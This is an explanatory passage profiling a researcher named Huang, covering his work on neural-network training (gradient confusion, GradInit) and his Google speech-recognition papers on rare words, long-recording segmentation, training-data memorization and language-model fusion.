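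$$\langle \nabla f_i(w), \nabla f_j(w)\rangle \ge -\eta$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $w$ is the weights. They proved that when $\eta$ is small, training gets close to a minimum quickly without having to shrink its steps, provided that the loss is smooth and has a suitable shape.

They also studied how a network's design affects confusion, mostly in networks with random initial weights. Their guarantee of low confusion is stronger for wider networks and weaker for deeper ones. A weaker guarantee doesn't prove that deeper networks have more confusion, but in experiments on CIFAR-10 they did, and they trained more slowly. Wider networks had less confusion and trained faster. Combining two standard techniques, batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside a network) and skip connections (which let signals bypass layers), kept confusion fairly low even at 100 layers.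 Neither technique was enough alone. This helps to explain why engineers can train very deep networks.

Another way to make training easier is to choose better starting weights. *GradInit* (Zhu et al., 2021) describes an automatic method for this that works with any network design. Chen Zhu led the project, and Huang, by then at Google, is fifth of six authors in the published version. The method draws random weights as usual, then multiplies each block of weights by its own scale factor. It adjusts these factors to make the loss after the first training step as low as possible. A cap on the size of the gradient prevents it from achieving this with one huge step.

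The method relies on the unproven rule of thumb that a good first step leads to good training later. It worked well in practice and took less than 1% of the training time. One 19-layer network reached 47.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a single pass through the data, compared with 12.6% from standard starting weights. The final accuracies were much closer, at 95.1% and 94.4%. The final gain was larger for a 1,202-layer network, whose accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.2%. On ImageNet the improvement was only 0.3 percentage points.

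The CIFAR-10 figures may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the team chose one of its settings based on accuracy on the test images. GradInit was of more practical use for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Training the original version normally fails without a warm-up period of very small steps. With GradInit, the team trained one without a warm-up to translate German into English, and its translations scored as well as those from the best specialised method they tried.

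## What has he worked on at Google?

At Google, Huang has worked mainly on speech recognition. Most of his papers there, from 2021 to 2024, are about making recognizers more accurate on rare words and long recordings. One is about whether a recognizer can leak private text from its training set, and it is the closest to his earlier research on data poisoning.

The earliest paper to list Google as his affiliation is *Lookup-Table Recurrent Language Models for Long Tail Speech Recognition*, which Huang, Sainath and colleagues released in April 2021. *DeepErase* still listed Ernst & Young in 2019, so he probably moved between 2019 and April 2021. *MetaPoison* states that its authors had no affiliation with the AutoML team, but this doesn't narrow the dates because he could have been on another team at Google.

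His current position is less certain. His Google Research page lists him as a research scientist, but it is undated and includes no papers after 2022. An April 2026 copy of his scholar profile lists him at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, but this evidence is second-hand.

### How a speech recognizer works

A speech recognizer splits audio into short frames. Its encoder network turns the frames into numbers that describe the sounds. A much smaller decoder network combines those numbers with the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next wordpiece, which is a word or a fragment of one. The recognizer keeps a handful of likely partial transcripts, called the beam, extends them as more audio arrives, and drops any that become much less likely than the best one.

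The usual measure of quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "turn on the kitchen light" and the transcript reads "turn on kitchen lights now". One word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra, so the rate is 3/5, or 60%. Papers mostly report relative changes, so a drop from 20% to 18% counts as a 10% improvement.

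Rare words are hard to recognize because speech recognizers learn from transcribed recordings, which are scarcer than plain text. Google's team had about 290 million such recordings but 213 billion typed search queries, so a place name common in the queries may never occur in the recordings. The beam makes this worse because it keeps only a few candidate transcripts, and those with an unfamiliar word tend to be dropped early.

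Language model fusion brings in what a model has learned from text alone. For audio $x$, the program looks for the transcript $y$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda_2 \log p_{\text{ILM}}(y) + \lambda_1 \log p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

The first term is the recognizer's score for the transcript, and the last is the language model's. The middle term removes the influence of text patterns the recognizer learned from its training transcripts, so that they aren't counted twice. Engineers tune the two weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to minimize errors.

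### Rare words

A bigger language model can usually handle more rare words, but it also needs more computation, which is a problem for a product that has to answer quickly. Huang and colleagues found a way to make the model bigger with little extra computation. A language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each wordpiece. Looking up one row takes about the same amount of computation however long the table is, so the team added large tables in which the model looks up the sequence of the previous four wordpieces.

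With 4,096 wordpieces there are about 280 trillion such sequences, far too many to store. A formula assigns each sequence to one of $U$ rows, and many sequences share a row:

$$\text{row} = \Big(\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} t_i V^i\Big) \bmod U$$

Here $t_i$ is the number that stands for a wordpiece, $V$ is 4,096, $n$ is the sequence length, and "mod" means the remainder after dividing by $U$.

The team tested this on synthetic speech made from Google Maps queries. For words that were rare in the recordings but not in the text, the error rate fell from 56.8% to 43.5%. One correction changed "I'll go away" to "Algoa Bay". An ordinary language model needed 6.2 times as much computation to do as well.

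The 23.4% is relative to a small language model, though. In a preliminary test with a production-sized model and a smaller table, the gains on rare words were only about 1 to 2%. The tables may also store less than the paper suggests. $V$ and the table sizes the team tried are all powers of two, and with those numbers the formula's result depends on only two of the wordpieces in a sequence. If the team's code followed the formula exactly, this would explain why sequences of two wordpieces did almost as well as sequences of four or six, but it wouldn't affect the measured gains.

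Huang, Peyser and colleagues (2022), in *Sentence-Select*, changed the language model's training set instead. The 213 billion search queries were too many to train on even once, and a few, such as "weather", took up a large share. Typed queries also differ from spoken ones. The team dealt with these problems in three steps:

- **Thin out the repeats.** A query that occurred $f_0$ times now occurs $f_c \log(1 + f_0/f_c)$ times, where $f_c$ is a chosen cutoff. If $f_c$ were 100, a query with 10 copies would keep nearly all of them, but one with a million would keep about 920. Removing every duplicate didn't help, because it flattened the natural frequencies too much.
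- **Keep rare words.** One filter kept queries with a word that occurred fewer than 15 times in the transcripts of the recordings, after a spelling corrector had removed typos.
- **Keep queries that resemble speech.** Another filter compared how predictable each query was to a general language model and to one adapted to the transcripts. It kept the 6% that fitted the transcripts best by comparison.

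When used alone, the rare-word filter made recognition of ordinary voice searches slightly worse, and the speech filter made recognition of rare words worse. Together they cut the number of queries by a factor of 53, to about 4 billion. The error rate fell by 24%, from 25.8% to 19.6%, on sentences with words that were rare in the recordings but common in the text, and stayed at 5.6% on ordinary voice searches. According to the abstract, the 24% is relative to a model trained on the raw queries, but in the results table the comparison is with a model trained on the thinned-out set.

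The benefit for real users looks much smaller. The old and new systems gave different transcripts for 7.8% of live voice searches. Human raters checked 500 of those searches and found that only the new system was right in 32 cases and only the old one in 20. The team calls this difference "modestly significant", but a gap that size could easily be chance. Some of the losses came from the language model favoring rare words too strongly, as when "turn on chromecast tv" became "turn on konigsberg tv". Huang and Sainath are the inventors on Google's patent for the method, *Large-scale language model data selection for rare-word speech recognition* (2024).

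### Long recordings

Recognizers also make more mistakes on recordings that last tens of minutes, partly because the beam fills up with stale alternatives. The usual remedy is to cut the recording into segments. At each cut, the program keeps the best transcript so far and discards the alternatives. This makes room for new candidates, but the program can no longer correct the earlier text.

Most systems cut the audio wherever a separate detector finds a short silence, which in Google's case was 0.2 seconds. But people often pause mid-sentence. *E2E Segmenter* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone saying "Shaq... dunks". If the system cuts at the pause, it can finalize the first word as "shack" before it processes "dunks", which would have corrected the error.

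Their recognizer uses both the sound and the words so far to decide where to cut speech into segments. An extra output layer gives the probability that a segment has just ended. Since nobody had marked the correct cuts in the training recordings, a program added them at the end of each recording and at silences of at least 1.2 seconds. It skipped silences after a drawn-out word ("heyyy") or a filler ("um"), where the speaker probably has more to say.

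On two sets of YouTube videos, the error rate was 6.1% and 8.5% lower than with the silence detector. Google Research still shows 5%, from an earlier abstract. The final text also arrived 130 and 250 milliseconds sooner. On the longer videos, the error reduction shrank to 3.1% when the system skipped silent stretches, which devices do to save computation.

The team then adapted this to Google's more accurate recognizers, which run two passes at once. A fast pass produces text as the person speaks, and a slower one runs 0.9 seconds behind to use the sound after each word. When the fast pass makes a cut, the slow pass has not yet reached the last words. Huang, Chang and colleagues solved this in *E2E Segmentation in a Two-Pass Cascaded Encoder ASR Model* (2022) by feeding the slow pass copies of the latest frame in place of sound that had not yet arrived.

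In *Semantic Segmentation with Bidirectional Language Models Improves Long-form ASR*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used sentence ends instead of pauses as the training signal. They trained a language model on punctuated web text and used it to mark where sentences end in the transcripts. Huang, Hao Zhang and Shankar Kumar are equal first authors. The table gives word error rates in percent on the same 77 YouTube videos and the median delay before the fast pass made its final cut.

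| How the system chooses cuts | Fast pass only | Both passes | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence detector | 19.1 | 16.2 | 380 |
| Recognizer trained on pauses | 18.7 | 15.9 | 240 |
| Recognizer trained on sentence ends | 18.1 | 16.4 | 180 |

Cutting at sentence ends worked best for the fast pass on its own, which is closer to how most recognizers run, but worst with both passes together. The team suspects that the cuts now come so soon after the last word that the copied frame contains speech instead of silence, and that the slow pass turns this speech into words nobody said. This is plausible because most of the added errors were extra words.

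### Memorized training data

The language model in a speech recognizer often trains on transcripts of what users said, which can include credit card numbers and other private details. Earlier research showed that language models memorize some of the rare sequences they train on. In *Detecting Unintended Memorization in Language-Model-Fused ASR*, Huang, Chien and colleagues (2022) asked whether an outsider could detect this memorization only by playing audio to the recognizer and reading the transcripts.

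The team planted random six-letter strings, called canaries, in a training set of about 300 million transcripts. One example was "o e g d b u". Of the canaries, 16,384 occurred once each, and smaller groups occurred 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times. About 309 million such strings are possible, so a model has almost no chance of guessing one it hasn't seen. After training, the team turned the canaries into synthetic speech and counted the recognizer's errors. Only the language model had trained on the canaries, so any memory of them had to come from that model.

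Errors could also have fallen because the language model had learned to expect strings of single letters. To separate this effect from memorization, the team trained an identical model on a different set of random strings. On canaries that occurred once in the training data, the error rate was 34.5% with a language model trained on no such strings, 24.2% with the model trained on different ones, and 21.2% with the model trained on the canaries themselves. So about 10 points of the improvement came from learning the format and 3 from memorization. Larger language models memorized more, while the smallest one, with 9 million weights, showed no sign of memorizing canaries that occurred once.

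To test whether an attacker could tell if a particular string was in the training set, the team added noise to the audio of the last part of each string, which made the recognizer rely more on its language model. They guessed that a string was in the training set if the transcript was still exactly right. This happened 13% of the time with a model that had seen none of the strings. The rate was 18% for strings that the model had seen once, about 50% for those it had seen eight times, and nearly 70% for those it had seen sixteen times.

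The difference between 13% and 18% is clear across thousands of canaries but is little help in judging any single one. So a phrase that occurs once is fairly safe from this test, while one that occurs eight times is much more exposed. The attacker also needs to have the phrase already, because the method can only confirm a guess. Confirming a guess is still a privacy problem if the phrase is a password or an account number. The risk may be greater for personalized recognizers, whose language models can train on a user's contacts or typing.

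The team then tested a remedy called per-example gradient clipping, which limits how much any one example can change the weights in a training step:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient from one example, $\|g\|$ is its length and $C$ is the maximum length allowed. Without clipping, the error rate on canaries that occurred once was 15.5% lower than the comparison model's. When the limit was strict enough to shorten 99% of the gradients, the gap fell to 3.6%, and the error rate on real voice searches barely changed. Clipping had little effect on canaries that occurred 16 or 32 times.

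Differential privacy combines clipping with added noise to give a formal privacy guarantee, which clipping alone does not provide. Huang and colleagues say that strong guarantees tend to make large models unacceptably inaccurate. The *Witches' Brew* tests also showed this trade-off.

Later studies extended the canary method to the recognizer itself. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) used sped-up speech as canaries and found that clipping removed the memorization it had measured. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) tested clipping per processor core instead of per example. Ordinary training left traces of canaries that occurred once, but with this clipping, traces appeared only when a canary occurred at least four times. *Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models* (Liu, 2025) studied how to remove a person's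 data from a recognizer without retraining it from the start.

Like Huang's poisoning papers, the canary study plants a small number of chosen examples in a large training set and measures their effect on the trained model. But the danger is different, because memorization lets an outsider learn about the data rather than control the model. The canary paper doesn't mention poisoning, so the connection may just be a continuing interest in how individual examples affect a model.

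### Large language models

By 2024, Huang was working with much larger models. *Multilingual and Fully Non-Autoregressive ASR with Large Language Model Fusion* (Huang, Allauzen and colleagues, 2024) combined Google's 2-billion-weight Universal Speech Model with PaLM 2, a large language model. Models this big are slow when they generate text one piece at a time, so the recognizer processes each eight-second segment of audio at once and proposes 16 transcripts. PaLM 2 scores these in parallel, using the text of the previous two segments as context.

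This lowered the error rate by an average of 10.8% on a public multilingual test and 3.6% on YouTube videos in 15 languages, without raising it for any language. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. On English YouTube videos, a version with 128 million weights reduced errors by 3.4%, while one with 340 billion, more than 2,600 times as many, reduced them by 5.0%.

Careful cutting also seemed to matter less. With this recognizer, cutting every eight seconds worked slightly better than using a silence detector, the opposite of the earlier result. The team attributes this to the recognizer's prediction for each frame not depending on the text before it, so a cut in the middle of a word does little harm. They did not test the cutting methods from their earlier papers.

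*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of Google's general-purpose AI models, also lists a "Ronny Huang" as an author. This is probably him, since his patent with Sainath also names him as "Ronny Huang". But the report has 3,295 authors, according to Briefly's *Why it takes 3,295 people to write one Google AI paper*, so the credit does not show what he did or whether it involved speech.
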